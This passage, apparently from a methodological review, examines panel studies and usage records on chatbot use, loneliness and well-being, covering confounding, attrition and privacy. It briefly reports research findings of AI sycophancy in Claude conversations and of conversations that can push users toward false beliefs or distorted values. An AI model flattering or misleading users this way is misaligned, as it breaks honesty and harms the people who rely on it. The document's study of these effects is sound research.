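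*Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* (2025), a Japanese study, followed 3,533 adults for six months and distinguished seven uses, including conversation, seeking advice, programming and translation. At a single point in time, people who asked ChatGPT questions or sought its advice were lonelier, and through that loneliness had lower well-being. This indirect link disappeared when the researchers fitted a *latent change model*, which estimates how much each person changed and relates changes in one thing to changes in another.

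The researchers suggest that the effects may be short-lived. But lonely people may simply ask ChatGPT for more advice year after year, as the usually lonely half of the 400 do. Loneliness and asking for advice would then be linked in any single survey, even if changes in one were not linked to changes in the other.

Well-being declined over time among people who used ChatGPT for programming, and loneliness did not account for the decline. This was the one link that appeared among the seven uses tested, so it could be chance. Programmers may also have had a difficult six months at work for reasons unrelated to their use of ChatGPT.

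*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* (Hu, 2026) found yet another pattern among 1,200 Chinese students, surveyed three times in one term, about eight weeks apart. It measured how supported students felt by chatbots, not how much they used them. Feeling more supported at the second wave predicted less loneliness at the third (−0.17 standard deviations), but the link from the first wave to the second was not significant (−0.04). But students who felt more supported also became more anxious about dealing with people over both intervals (0.16 each time), and anxious students became lonelier.

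Hu tried to fit the version with random intercepts, but it did not converge, so the results come from the ordinary model. They may partly reflect lasting differences between students. For example, socially anxious students may always find chatbots more supportive than other students do. Hu also recruited whole classes but had no record of which class each student was in, so the p-values are probably too small. Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. The average depression score was 12.4 at both the second and third waves, with a similar spread, yet the reported share of students above the screening threshold of 10 rose from 55% to 73%.

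### A chain of causes with only two waves

If chatbot use does come before loneliness, a panel may be able to show why. The most obvious explanation is that time with a chatbot displaces time with people. Researchers call an intermediate step like this a *mediator*. *Living with AI Companions* tested two possible mediators, continued chatbot use and in-person time with other people, among the 439 Character.AI users who returned after about a year.

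Users tended to keep their place relative to others in how intensively they used the chatbots. Those one standard deviation above average at the first wave were, on average, 0.42 standard deviations above average at the second. This does not mean that average use stayed the same. Heavier users at the first wave also went on to use the chatbots more for companionship and to confide in them more.

Writing $X$ for intensity of use and $W$ for well-being, with subscripts for the wave, the first analysis was essentially

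$$X_2=aX_1+\dots$$

$$W_2=rW_1+bX_2+cX_1+\dots$$

The dots stand for age, gender and other adjustments. The direct link from early use to later well-being, $c$, was −0.03, with a plausible range from −0.13 to 0.06. The indirect link through later use is the product of two coefficients:

$$ab=0.42\times(-0.08)\approx-0.03$$

This result was statistically significant (p = 0.025) but tiny, at roughly −0.05 points on the seven-point well-being scale. It grew in size to −0.06 when the researchers left out the 108 people who had stopped using chatbots. The results for confiding in a chatbot and for companionship were similar or weaker. The companionship result was significant when the researchers classified users' own descriptions of their chatbots (p = 0.037), but not when they used a multiple-choice question that they had reworded between waves (p = 0.103).

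The study followed people for a year, but this adds little support to its argument. The coefficient $a$ is large because habits persist, so whether $ab$ differs from zero depends almost entirely on $b$, the link between use and well-being measured *in the same survey*. Someone who became miserable in the eleventh month and turned to Character.AI for comfort would contribute to $b$ just as much as someone Character.AI had made miserable. The model has no path from early well-being to later use, so it could not be used to detect this kind of reverse causation.

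The second analysis adds time with other people. Heavier users at the second wave spent less time with others in person (−0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher well-being (0.14). Multiplying the two gives an indirect link of −0.02. All three measurements come from the second wave, and the researchers did not ask about in-person contact at the first wave, so nobody knows whether it fell. The numbers would look the same if the chatbot had not displaced any contact and some people had always had little company, felt worse for it and chatted more.

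Zhang and colleagues recognised part of the problem and tried to reconstruct use between the two waves. They blended each person's two measurements in varying proportions, added random noise and repeated the analysis. The link between use and well-being stayed negative throughout, which they take as evidence of robustness. But a blend of two measurements contains no new information about the months between them. The link also weakened as the blend gave more weight to use at the first wave, a year before the second. Either a harm that fades quickly or unhappy people turning to chatbots would produce that pattern.

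To test properly whether AI use affects well-being by displacing contact with people, researchers would measure use in the first wave, contact in the second and well-being in the third. They would also adjust for earlier contact and earlier well-being, so that each link describes a change. A two-wave study can do part of this by estimating separately whether early use predicts a change in contact and whether early contact predicts a change in well-being. Multiplying the two estimates assumes that each link stays the same size over time, and it requires measuring contact in the first wave.

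### Why the results conflict

Set side by side, the panels look contradictory:

| Participants | Time between waves | Earlier use or experience | Later outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults in four countries | 4 months | Frequency of social use | Emotional isolation | More isolated |
| Adults in four countries | 4 months | Frequency of social use | Social connection | No significant link |
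| Character.AI users | About 12 months | Intensity of use | Well-being | No significant direct link |
| Japanese adults | Within 6 months | Asking questions, seeking advice | Well-being, through loneliness | No link over time |
| Chinese students | About 8 weeks | Feeling supported by chatbots | Loneliness | Less lonely, second interval only |
| Chinese students | About 8 weeks | Feeling supported by chatbots | Social anxiety | More anxious |

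Part of the disagreement may come from differences in the time between survey waves. Suppose an extra standard deviation of chatbot use adds 0.05 standard deviations of loneliness a month later, and that both use and loneliness carry over from month to month with a coefficient of 0.8. The effect after $k$ months is then $k\times0.05\times0.8^{k-1}$, which is 0.08 after two months, 0.10 after four and 0.05 after twelve. The same process would look twice as strong in a panel surveyed every four months as in one surveyed yearly, and a small yearly panel could easily miss it.

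Timing of this kind changes the size of an effect but not its direction, so it cannot explain why chatbot use was associated with more isolation in one panel and less loneliness in another. A likelier reason is that the two studies measured different things. Folk and Dunn measured how often people used chatbots. Hu asked students whether chatbots made them feel cared for, which doesn't depend only on how long they use them. A student who gets a good answer from a chatbot and then calls a friend would score high for support and low for frequency.

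Fewer panels tested the reverse, whether loneliness leads to chatbot use, but their results are more consistent. In the four-country panel, isolation and a lack of connection both predicted more social chatbot use four months later. The claim that lonely people seek out chatbots is therefore better supported than the claim that chatbots make people lonely. The two-week trial of giving up AI assistants somewhat supports the second claim, but it mostly concerned use for work, not chatting for company.

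### Students, older people and people with few friends

The panels could also show whether chatbots affect some groups differently. There are two old and opposing views of who gains most from going online. The *social compensation* view is that people with little company do, because they have the most to make up for. The *social enhancement* view is that people who already have company gain most, as the extraverts in the HomeNet team's second panel did.

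Hu tested this directly and found evidence for enhancement. Among students who began the term with strong support from family and friends, feeling supported by chatbots predicted less loneliness at the third wave (−0.29). Among students with weak support, there was almost no association (−0.02), and the difference between the groups was statistically significant. Feeling supported by chatbots therefore had no apparent benefit for students with weak support, though it did not appear to make them lonelier.

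An earlier study from the same Stanford laboratory as the Character.AI panel found that people with limited social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower well-being (Stanford HAI, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, 2026). That study surveyed people only once, so they may have sought support because they already felt bad. The year-long follow-up could have helped settle this, but it did not compare people with large and small networks.

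The evidence on older people is thinner still. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* found that older people in Guangzhou who used AI for company were less lonely. But it too was a single survey, and older people who manage to use a chatbot for company may be healthier, better educated or closer to grandchildren who set it up for them.

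Some panels exclude non-users by design. The Character.AI study required participants to have used the service for over a month and talked to at least three of its characters. Hu excluded students who had not used an AI chat tool in the previous three months. Neither study can show what happens when someone starts using these tools. The four-country panel comes closest, because only 26–30% of its participants reported using chatbots socially at any one wave, so it could capture people starting and stopping.

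More panels are needed. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (Yan, 2026) reviewed 51 peer-reviewed works on engagement with chatbots and dependence on them. Only 22 were empirical studies of factors associated with such use, and most of these surveyed people once. Yan rated six as moderately informative about the direction of cause and effect, 16 as less so and none as strong. Student and Chinese samples were especially common, and hardly any study compared cultures directly. Yan selected and rated the works alone and excluded preprints, so the counts are rough, but they suggest that researchers know far more about who uses chatbots heavily than about what happens to those people afterwards.

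### Events between the waves

Random intercepts don't adjust for *time-varying confounders*, which are causes that come and go, such as a lost job. Knowing the order of events may not help either. Suppose a woman hears in May that her office will close in September, and she starts spending her evenings with a chatbot. By September she has lost her colleagues and is lonelier than usual. Because her extra chatting came first, her case would count as evidence that chatbots make people lonely, even in a model with random intercepts.

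Let $\delta$ be the effect of such a hidden trouble on later loneliness, and $\lambda$ the amount by which the trouble tends to rise with chatbot use among people who are otherwise alike. A model that leaves the trouble out will estimate roughly

$$\beta+\delta\lambda$$

instead of $\beta$. If $\delta$ is 0.3 and $\lambda$ is 0.2, both in standard deviations, the panel will show an effect of 0.06 even if chatbots do nothing. That is about the size of the links in the Character.AI study, so a modest hidden cause would be enough to produce them.

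To check for some of these causes, Folk and Dunn asked about major life events, such as moving house, a break-up, a new relationship or becoming a parent. Hedrih reports that people who had been through such events did not go on to use chatbots more, so these events are unlikely to explain the link with isolation. Slower troubles, such as a worsening illness or a lapsing friendship, are harder to capture in a list of events.

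Adjusting for more variables doesn't always help. In Hu's panel, the link between feeling supported by chatbots and later loneliness was −0.09 with minimal adjustment and −0.17 with full adjustment, which included depressive symptoms. Depression may well lead students both to seek support from a chatbot and to feel lonely, which is a reason to adjust for it. But if talking to a chatbot also relieves or deepens depression, adjusting for depression removes part of the effect under study. Epidemiologists can handle this by giving more weight to people whose level of use was unusual given their history, but this only accounts for causes that researchers recorded.

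Researchers can also test for hidden causes by checking whether chatting for company predicts something it should not affect, such as whether someone's employer closes an office. If heavier social use of chatbots predicts office closures four months later, people are probably turning to chatbots because they can see trouble coming, and the same trouble may explain their later loneliness. Surveying people more often does not replace such checks. Weekly questionnaires would show precisely when the woman began chatting more, but researchers would still blame the chatbot unless someone had asked her about work.

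## Company usage records and linked surveys

Researchers could use a company's usage records to tell to the minute when the woman whose office was closing began to chat more with the AI. If she mentioned the closure, they could also tell why. The records do not depend on memory, cover the months between survey waves, and include both her questions and the AI's answers.

But the records cover only what happens inside the product. The company could see her asking for help with job applications without learning whether she found a job or how lonely she was by September. If she spent half her evenings with a rival chatbot, the records would understate how much she used chatbots. If she stopped using the product, the company could not tell whether she had made new friends, switched products or become depressed. Researchers can fill some of these gaps with a *linked survey*, in which they ask users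 about their lives and match each person's answers to their usage records.

### Reported and recorded use

Asking people how much they use a product is cheaper than obtaining usage records, but their answers are often wrong. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) combined 106 estimates from earlier research on digital media and found a correlation of only about 0.38 between self-reported and logged use. Questionnaires about problematic use correlated even more weakly with the logs.

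Errors of this size can hide a real effect. Suppose the true correlation between chatbot use and loneliness is 0.20, and people's errors in reporting their use are unrelated to how lonely they are. A study that relies on self-reports will find a correlation of about 0.38 × 0.20 = 0.076. The study would need about 1,350 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that correlation, compared with about 190 if it used accurate records.

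Errors in self-reported use can also make an effect appear where there is none. If lonely people feel guilty about the time they spend with a chatbot and overestimate it, reported use will rise with loneliness even if actual use does not. In a panel, the errors may also change between waves. After a summer of newspaper stories about dependence on chatbots, people might report less use in September than in March even though they use them just as much.

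Few studies have compared self-reported AI use with usage records. In one that did, a trial in which people gave up AI assistants for two weeks, participants reported a lasting drop in use that the shared ChatGPT records did not clearly confirm.

### Claude users in March and September

Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), published on 2 December, combines a panel survey with interviews and usage records. According to *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), 2,192 Claude users answered the survey in March and 624 of them answered again in September. *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026), on the news site iFeng (凤凰网), describes the participants as active, paying users.

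The survey had four measures of well-being. It also asked about *deliberate use*, meaning whether people choose when to use AI and feel in control of it, or turn to it out of habit.

| Measure | What it covers | Positive in March | Change by September | Correlation with deliberate use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | How well life is going overall | 70% | Not significant | 0.17 |
| Capability | Confidence in one's own skills | 92% | Fell from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5 | 0.21 |
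| Self-knowledge | Knowing what one thinks and why | 85% | Not significant | 0.36 |
| Relationships | Closeness to other people | 60% | Not significant | 0.29 |

The fall in capability is small, equivalent to one participant in eleven dropping by a full point and the rest not changing. The largest fall on any single question was 0.12 points, for whether people were building new skills and knowledge. Anthropic suggests that people may have felt they were improving more slowly than before.

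Among people aged 18 to 24, the fall was 0.27 points. 虎嗅网 reports this as the fall in the whole capability score, while 凤凰网 reports it as the fall on the question about new skills. Both describe it as three times the average. Three times the average fall is 0.27 for the whole score (3 × 0.09) but 0.36 for the single question, so the figure almost certainly refers to the whole score.

The strength of the evidence for an age difference depends partly on how many young people returned for the second wave. If 60 did, and individual changes had a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the plausible range would be about 0.12 to 0.42. Picking out the age group with the largest fall also tends to exaggerate that fall. Many young people start a course or a first job in September, which can make them feel less capable. A third wave the following March would help to show whether the fall was seasonal, and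 a comparison group of young people who don't use Claude would help even more. Anthropic had no such group, but it now plans to study young people beyond its own users.

The interviews give some support to the age difference. An AI interviewed 535 people about their abilities, and 15% said that at least one skill had deteriorated. The share was 25% among those aged 18 to 24 and 7% among those aged 45 and over. A much larger share, 80%, described a skill they had improved or acquired. However, 69% of the descriptions of new skills involved relying on AI, compared with 39% of the descriptions of improved ones, so people might lose many of the new skills if they lost access to AI.

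An average can hide opposite experiences. For example, participants mentioned writing code line by line 125 times. They described it as a skill they had gained in 31% of these mentions, one they had handed over to AI in 32%, and one they were losing in 17%. Anthropic suspects that the gains came from beginners and the losses from people who could already program.

People who said a skill had deteriorated did not rate their overall capability significantly lower than others rated theirs. Anthropic suggests they may count what they can do with AI as their own ability. If so, the capability score could stay level even as people became unable to work without Claude. Anthropic did not test anyone's skills, so its panel cannot show whether the young participants had lost ability or only confidence.

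### Amount of use and manner of use

Anthropic compared the March answers with usage records and found almost no correlation between any of the four measures and time spent on Claude.ai, days active, number of conversations or time since signing up. Neither the heaviest 5% of users nor the heaviest 1% were significantly worse off, though these groups were small. People who made more use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, were slightly more satisfied with life, possibly because higher earners both use it more and have more to be satisfied about.

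Changes in use between March and September were also mostly unrelated to changes in well-being. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the questionnaires were imprecise. Anthropic wrote its own scales, and their *Cronbach's alpha*, a measure of how well the questions on a scale agree with each other, was between 0.60 and 0.69. If $\rho$ is a scale's reliability at each wave and $r$ the correlation between people's scores at the two waves, the reliability of the change in score is

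$$\frac{\rho-r}{1-r}$$

With $\rho=0.65$ and, say, $r=0.5$, this is only 0.3, so most of the measured change in any one person would be noise. A true correlation of 0.2 between changes in use and changes in well-being would show up as about 0.11, which a panel of 624 would detect almost 80% of the time. A true correlation of 0.1 would show up as about 0.05, which the panel would detect just over a quarter of the time. The results are therefore evidence against a strong link, but not against a weak one.

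Deliberate use was more clearly linked to well-being than hours of use were, much as players' attitudes were in the video game studies. But this comparison is somewhat biased against hours, because the same questionnaire measured both deliberate use and well-being. Anything that makes a person answer generously raises both scores but doesn't affect the usage record. After Anthropic adjusted for the tendency to give high ratings, the links with self-knowledge and relationships remained fairly clear, while the other two weakened.

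The link with self-knowledge is the strongest and the least surprising, because someone who agrees that they rely on their own judgement in making decisions will probably also agree that they think before using AI. Age could account for part of all four links, because deliberate use rose from 3.54 out of 5 among the youngest users to 4.50 among those 65 and over, and older people also scored higher on well-being. The direction of cause is also unclear. Anthropic suggests that people who feel cut off from others may open Claude by reflex when they could have asked a friend. A trial could test whether more deliberate use improves well-being by randomly assigning some users a prompt to state their purpose before each conversation.

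The records are most useful for showing how Claude behaved towards different groups. In the spring, 8% of women's conversations contained a clearly sycophantic reply, compared with 2.6% of men's. When Anthropic counted each user equally, the gap was 6.1 percentage points, and adjusting for the kind of conversation reduced it to 2.3. By September the shares had fallen to 1% for women and 0.5% for men, and Anthropic attributes part of the drop to its work on reducing sycophancy. A questionnaire would probably have missed this, since people often mistake flattery for good judgement.

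The study also compared men and women. Men who used Claude more for emotional support felt less capable, while women showed no clear link, but the difference between men and women was not statistically significant.

### ChatGPT's heaviest voice users

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had earlier linked a survey to usage records, though they surveyed people only once. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) compared two groups of people who used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode. "Power users" had been among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day, and the control group was a random sample of voice mode users. The researchers ran automated classifiers on over 3 million conversations for signs of loneliness, dependence, affection and other emotional content, and followed about 6,000 heavy users for three months.

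In a pop-up survey, 1,743 power users and 2,333 control users gave broadly similar answers. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to be upset by changes to its voice or personality, though only a minority of either group considered it a friend. But the classifiers generally found emotional content more often in power users' conversations, and a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of it. With the survey alone, researchers would have seen little difference between the two groups. The survey may also have missed many power users, because it appeared only on ChatGPT's website and voice mode had at first been available only on phones.

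Researchers who follow power users over time have to allow for regression to the mean. Someone can be classed as a power user because of a single day of 300 messages after a break-up. When their use returns to normal, an analyst might wrongly conclude that power users tire of the voice mode. Researchers can avoid this by selecting power users from one month's records and measuring change from the next month onward.

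### Trends in pooled conversations

Companies more often analyse large samples of conversations without linking them to individuals. The largest such study of possible harm, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), examined 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for *disempowerment potential*. The paper uses this term for a conversation's potential to lead someone to false beliefs, to values that are not really their own, or to actions that go against their values.

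The conversations came from one week in December 2025. Anthropic reports that about 1 in 1,300 had severe potential to lead users to false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 to distort their values, and 1 in 6,000 to distort their actions. Users gave potentially disempowering conversations a thumbs-up more often than usual. Approval fell below average when there were signs that users had acted on distorted values or sent messages Claude had written for them, but users who seemed to have acted on false beliefs continued to approve.

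Researchers cannot tell from a rate per conversation how many people are affected. Suppose everyone has 100 conversations a year. If severe cases of false belief were spread at random, about 7% of users would have at least one. If they all occurred among people who had them in one conversation in ten, fewer than 1% of users would be affected, but much more seriously. Developers would need to improve the model in the first case, but in the second they would need a way to notice particular people in trouble. Researchers would need records that track individual users to tell the two cases apart.

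Anthropic also found that moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. This trend comes from conversations that users chose to rate, because Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude.ai conversations only for a limited time. Anthropic says it cannot pinpoint the cause of the increase.

The difficulty applies to any pooled trend. Let $s_{gt}$ be the share of conversations that come from group $g$ at time $t$, and $r_{gt}$ the rate of worrying conversations within that group. The pooled rate is

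$$R_t=\sum_g s_{gt}\,r_{gt}$$

and its change splits into two parts:

$$\Delta R=\sum_g \bar{s}_g\,\Delta r_g+\sum_g \bar{r}_g\,\Delta s_g$$

where $\bar{s}_g$ and $\bar{r}_g$ are averages of the two times. The first sum is the change within groups and the second is the change in who is using the product. In the following example, either one produces the same rise:

| | Share of conversations seeking personal advice | Worrying rate among these | Worrying rate among all others | Pooled rate |
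|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10% | 2.0% | 0.1% | 0.29% |
| Second year, if users changed | 10% | 3.9% | 0.1% | 0.48% |
| Second year, if the user base changed | 20% | 2.0% | 0.1% | 0.48% |

Rates differ enough between topics that a change in the mix of conversations can meaningfully change the pooled rate. Anthropic found disempowerment potential in about 9.5% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in almost none about software. If 3% of all conversations moved from software to relationships and lifestyle, the pooled rate would rise by nearly 0.3 percentage points without any topic becoming riskier.

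The makeup of Claude's user base could change. In surveys by the research group Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos, the share of US adults who had used Claude in the past week rose from 3.0% to 4.3% during March and April 2026. These estimates are uncertain, but if they are right, about 30% of the users in the last survey were new, even if nobody had left.

The disempowering share of rated conversations can rise even when the number of disempowering conversations stays the same. Suppose that out of 1,000 rated conversations, 600 are complaints about wrong answers and 10 are disempowering. If a better model halves the complaints, 700 rated conversations remain, and the disempowering share rises from 1% to 1.4%. Anthropic lists this as one possible explanation for its trend.

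New features can also shift a pooled figure. Anthropic found that people worked with Claude, rather than handing it the whole task, in 52% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025, a rise of 5 percentage points. It suggested that new features such as memory and file creation might be responsible.

Comparing new and long-term users in the same sample doesn't show how individual users change. In a forthcoming book, Carrigan argues that people who start by giving a chatbot tasks tend to drift into telling it about their lives. Carrigan (2026), in *Regular Claude users are slightly less likely to have personal conversations*, acknowledges that an Anthropic finding challenges this idea, because people who had used Claude for at least six months had 10% fewer personal conversations than newer users. But the finding is weak evidence against the idea, because people who came mainly for company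 may have left before six months. The same selection problem affects the higher success rate found among longer-term users. To test the idea, Anthropic would have to compare each person's first month with their seventh and include those who left before then.

### Who can use the records

Almost all of this evidence comes from the companies whose products are being studied. The finding that hours of use have little to do with well-being is convenient for a company that sells AI, so outsiders should be allowed to check it, though the company's interest is no reason to think the finding is false.

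Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a pilot the company ran that year with research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Each group wrote questions for Claude to answer about every conversation in a sample, such as whether Claude disagreed with the user. The groups first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Anthropic then ran the questions on about 250,000 Claude conversations for each group. It returned only counts and short descriptions of clusters of similar conversations, so nobody outside the company saw the transcripts.

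The groups chose their own questions and may publish results that embarrass Anthropic. Anthropic could review their work only for privacy, confidential information, misuse and accuracy. But it picked groups it already knew, paid for the analyses and made the final decision about which results to release. It removed or redacted between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters, and dropped one of Oxford's questions because its wording had probably produced misleading descriptions. These cuts are modest, but the groups had to rely on Anthropic's account of what the missing clusters contained.

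The larger limitation for longitudinal research is that the pilot did not follow anyone over time. Each group received a single sample from April and May. According to Anthropic, the Oxford group found that people tended to be more positive in conversations where Claude was warm, but this doesn't show whether those people were any happier in June.

Researchers can avoid depending on the company by asking users to donate their own data. People in the EU have a legal right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, and they may pass it on to researchers. Researchers could then combine a participant's records from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which no single company can do. However, donors are unlikely to be typical users. Only about half the participants in the trial of giving up AI assistants shared their ChatGPT records, and those with the most painful conversations may have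 been the least willing. People who have left a product may also have deleted their history.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, researchers can also request data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to society, including risks to mental health. A national regulator approves the researchers, so a company can't choose who studies it. But this right covers only services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. Lawmakers had social networks, online shops and search engines in mind, and the right covers an AI assistant only if the Commission has designated the assistant or a search service within it.

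### Following people without exposing them

Privacy is a serious argument against following individuals. One conversation may reveal only that someone is getting divorced, but a year of conversations may also reveal that the same person moved house in May, has a child with asthma, retrained as a nurse and keeps bees. If each of these five facts were independently true of one user in 20, only one user in 3.2 million would match all five. A neighbour who knew these facts could recognise the person's record even with the name removed, and then read everything else in it.

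Anthropic's pilot avoided much of this risk by drawing a new random sample for each study, so nobody could combine results about one person. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published clusters and failed, though they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic says it would have to reconsider its reasoning about combining studies if it supported longitudinal research, so the specialists' failure does not show that panel members would be equally hard to identify.

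The safest approach is to keep the link between a person's conversations inside the company and release only results about groups. Phang and colleagues attached classifier labels to each user's internal identifier without storing the conversations for the study. Labelling this way also works when conversations are kept only briefly, if the company starts at the first wave. Researchers could then request the average change among, say, users who were lonely in March without receiving any individual's record. In its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) used a privacy-preserving system to link survey answers about work to Claude usage data, so companies can already do the linking.

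Group results can still reveal one person's answers. If a company publishes totals for 50 people in March and for the 49 who remain in September, someone who knows who left may be able to work out that person's answers. Companies usually guard against this by withholding results for small groups, and Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group size substantially. But the people at greatest risk may belong to small groups, such as users with psychosis or speakers of a minority language, and a high minimum would leave their results out of a study of who fares worse.

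For small groups, it would be better to recruit people who agree to be followed. Researchers could ask them separately for permission to use their survey answers, usage counts and conversations, and let them withdraw any permission later. Approved analysts could work with the data on a secure computer that doesn't allow copying, and an outside reviewer could check results before release. Researchers should ask people who won't share their usage counts or conversations to answer the surveys anyway. Comparing the two groups' answers would show whether people who share their records are doing better or worse than those who don't.

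## People who drop out

Participants may drop out before the next wave. If they leave for reasons unrelated to the AI, the study becomes less precise, but its averages stay about right. The averages can be misleading if the AI's effects on people also influence whether they return.

### How a harm shrinks

Suppose 1,000 people start using a chatbot. Over six months it lowers the well-being of 400 of them by one point and has no effect on the other 600, so the true average change is −0.40. When researchers invite everyone to a second survey, half of the unaffected users answer but only a quarter of the harmed users do, perhaps because they feel too low to bother. The average change among the 300 unaffected and 100 harmed people who answer is −100/400 = −0.25, which understates the harm by more than a third. Recruiting 100,000 people instead of 1,000 would not help, because the same response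 rates would give the same average.

If $r_i$ is person $i$'s chance of returning and $y_i$ is the change in their well-being, the error is

$$\text{observed average}-\text{true average}=\frac{\text{Cov}(r_i,y_i)}{\bar r}$$

In this example the covariance is 0.06 and the average chance of returning is 0.4, so the error is 0.06 / 0.4 = 0.15. Even heavy dropout causes bias only if people's chances of returning are related to how they have changed, and a high return rate limits that bias. If 80% of the harmed users and 95% of the others had returned, for an overall rate of 89%, the study's estimate would have been −0.36.

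Attrition can also make a chatbot's effect appear to differ between groups when it doesn't. Suppose the chatbot harms 40% of users in both group A and group B, lowering their scores by one point, and doesn't change the other users' scores. In group A, half of all users return, whether harmed or not. In group B, a quarter of the harmed users and half of the unharmed users return. The study will find an average change of −0.40 in group A and −0.25 in group B, which could make the chatbot seem worse for group A.

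### What the first survey can repair

Whether researchers can correct the error depends on why people left. Let $R=1$ if a person returns, $X$ be everything the study has recorded about them, and $Y$ be the outcome researchers want to measure.

Answers are *missing completely at random* if the chance of returning does not depend on $X$ or $Y$. They are *missing at random* if $P(R=1\mid X,Y)=P(R=1\mid X)$, so among people with the same recorded history, those who leave have done no better or worse than those who stay. The name is misleading, since people with different histories may leave at very different rates. Answers are *missing not at random* if the chance of returning depends on the unseen outcome even among people with the same recorded history.

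All three can occur among the 1,000 chatbot users:

| Situation | Who returns | Average change among them | After correction using the first survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | 40% of everyone | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Missing at random | 25% of users who were lonely at the first survey, 50% of the rest; the lonely users are the ones harmed | −0.25 | −0.40 |
| Missing not at random | 25% of harmed users, 50% of the rest; both gave the same answers at the first survey | −0.25 | −0.25 |

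The usual correction is *inverse-probability weighting*. Researchers use the first survey to estimate each person's chance of returning, $\hat p_i$, and count each person who returns $1/\hat p_i$ times:

$$\hat\mu=\frac{\sum_i y_i/\hat p_i}{\sum_i 1/\hat p_i}$$

When answers are missing at random, weighting gives the correct average. Each of the 100 lonely users who return counts four times and each of the 300 other users who return counts twice, so the average is −400/1,000 = −0.40. This requires that everyone had some chance of returning and that the researchers recorded whatever links returning to the outcome. Weighting also reduces precision. Here the 400 weighted answers are about as precise as 357 unweighted ones, and the loss grows steeply if someone with a 5% chance of returning has to stand in for 20 people.

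When the harm came later and nothing in the first survey predicted it, everyone has the same estimated chance of returning, so weighting changes nothing. Researchers often check for bias by comparing the first-wave answers of people who stayed with those of people who left, and here they would find no difference. They might then wrongly conclude that people had dropped out at random, although the study had lost three-quarters of the people the chatbot harmed.

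Real cases usually fall in between. Suppose half of the 1,000 users were lonely at the start, and the chatbot harmed 300 of these and 100 of the others. If harmed users still return at 25% and unharmed ones at 50%, weighting by loneliness moves the estimate only from −0.25 to −0.27. The change is small because, although loneliness predicts harm quite well here, harmed users still leave more often than equally lonely users who weren't harmed.

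An extra wave can help much more, but only if the harm shows before people leave. For example, if nearly everyone answers a short survey after three months, when the harmed users already feel a point worse, researchers can weight by those answers and recover almost the full −0.40.

*Full-information maximum likelihood* uses incomplete records in a different way. It does not fill in missing answers or discard people who lack some. Instead, it looks for the averages $\mu$ and the variances and correlations $\Sigma$ that make all the recorded answers most probable:

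$$\ell(\mu,\Sigma)=\sum_i\log f(y_i^{\text{recorded}};\mu,\Sigma)$$

Someone who answered in January and March but not in June contributes two answers. If people whose well-being fell by March usually stayed low in June, the model uses that pattern to estimate the June average. The method assumes that answers are missing at random given everything recorded, and that the model fits the data well. In the steering trial by Kirk and colleagues, 1,996 people rated an average of about 19 of their 20 conversations, so there were many partial records that a model of this general type could use.

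### How many people come back

AI studies have kept very different shares of their participants:

| Study | Length | People at the start | People who finished | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering trial, UK adults | 4 weeks | 2,028 | About 1,800 | 89% |
| Deactivation trial, ChatGPT users | 3 weeks | 625 | 500 | 80% |
| Four-country panel of adults | 12 months | 2,149 | 979 | 46% |
| Character.AI panel | About 12 months | 1,182 | 439 | 37% |
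| Claude user panel | 6 months | 2,192 | 624 | 28% |

These shares are not strictly comparable. In Folk and Dunn's four-country panel, 979 people answered all four surveys, and more may have answered any particular one. The figure for the Claude panel is a share of everyone surveyed in March. If Anthropic invited only 1,500 of them back, for example, 42% of those invited took part. People would then look more willing to return, but the September answers would still cover only 28% of the original sample.

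Study length only partly explains dropout. The seven-game study described earlier lost 62% of its players within two weeks, whereas the steering trial lost 11% in four weeks, even though participants were asked to talk to a chatbot every weekday. The same team's single-session trial lost 13% of its 1,506 participants, so the daily conversations probably did not drive many people away.

When few participants return, a study's result depends heavily on assumptions about the rest. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*, reports that outside experts flagged the high attrition in the Claude panel. Among the 624 who returned, confidence in their own capability fell by an average of 0.09 points out of five. If the other 1,568 had gained just under 0.04 points each, the average for the whole March sample would not have changed. If they had lost 0.2 points each, the whole sample's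 average would have fallen by 0.17 points, nearly twice the reported figure.

Unlike most researchers, Anthropic had matched survey answers to usage records. Where participants' consent allows, it could therefore check how people who ignored the September survey used Claude after March. If many of them had stopped using it in April, weighting on that fact would make the missing-at-random assumption more believable, because the records continue after the last survey answer. But the records would not show whether a person stopped because they had become miserable.

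### A year on Character.AI

*Living with AI Companions* recruited its participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. By the follow-up, 59.5% of the original participants (about 704 people) were no longer active on Prolific, and the study had no other way to reach them. They made up 95% of everyone the study lost. Of the roughly 478 who remained on Prolific, 439 (92%) answered.

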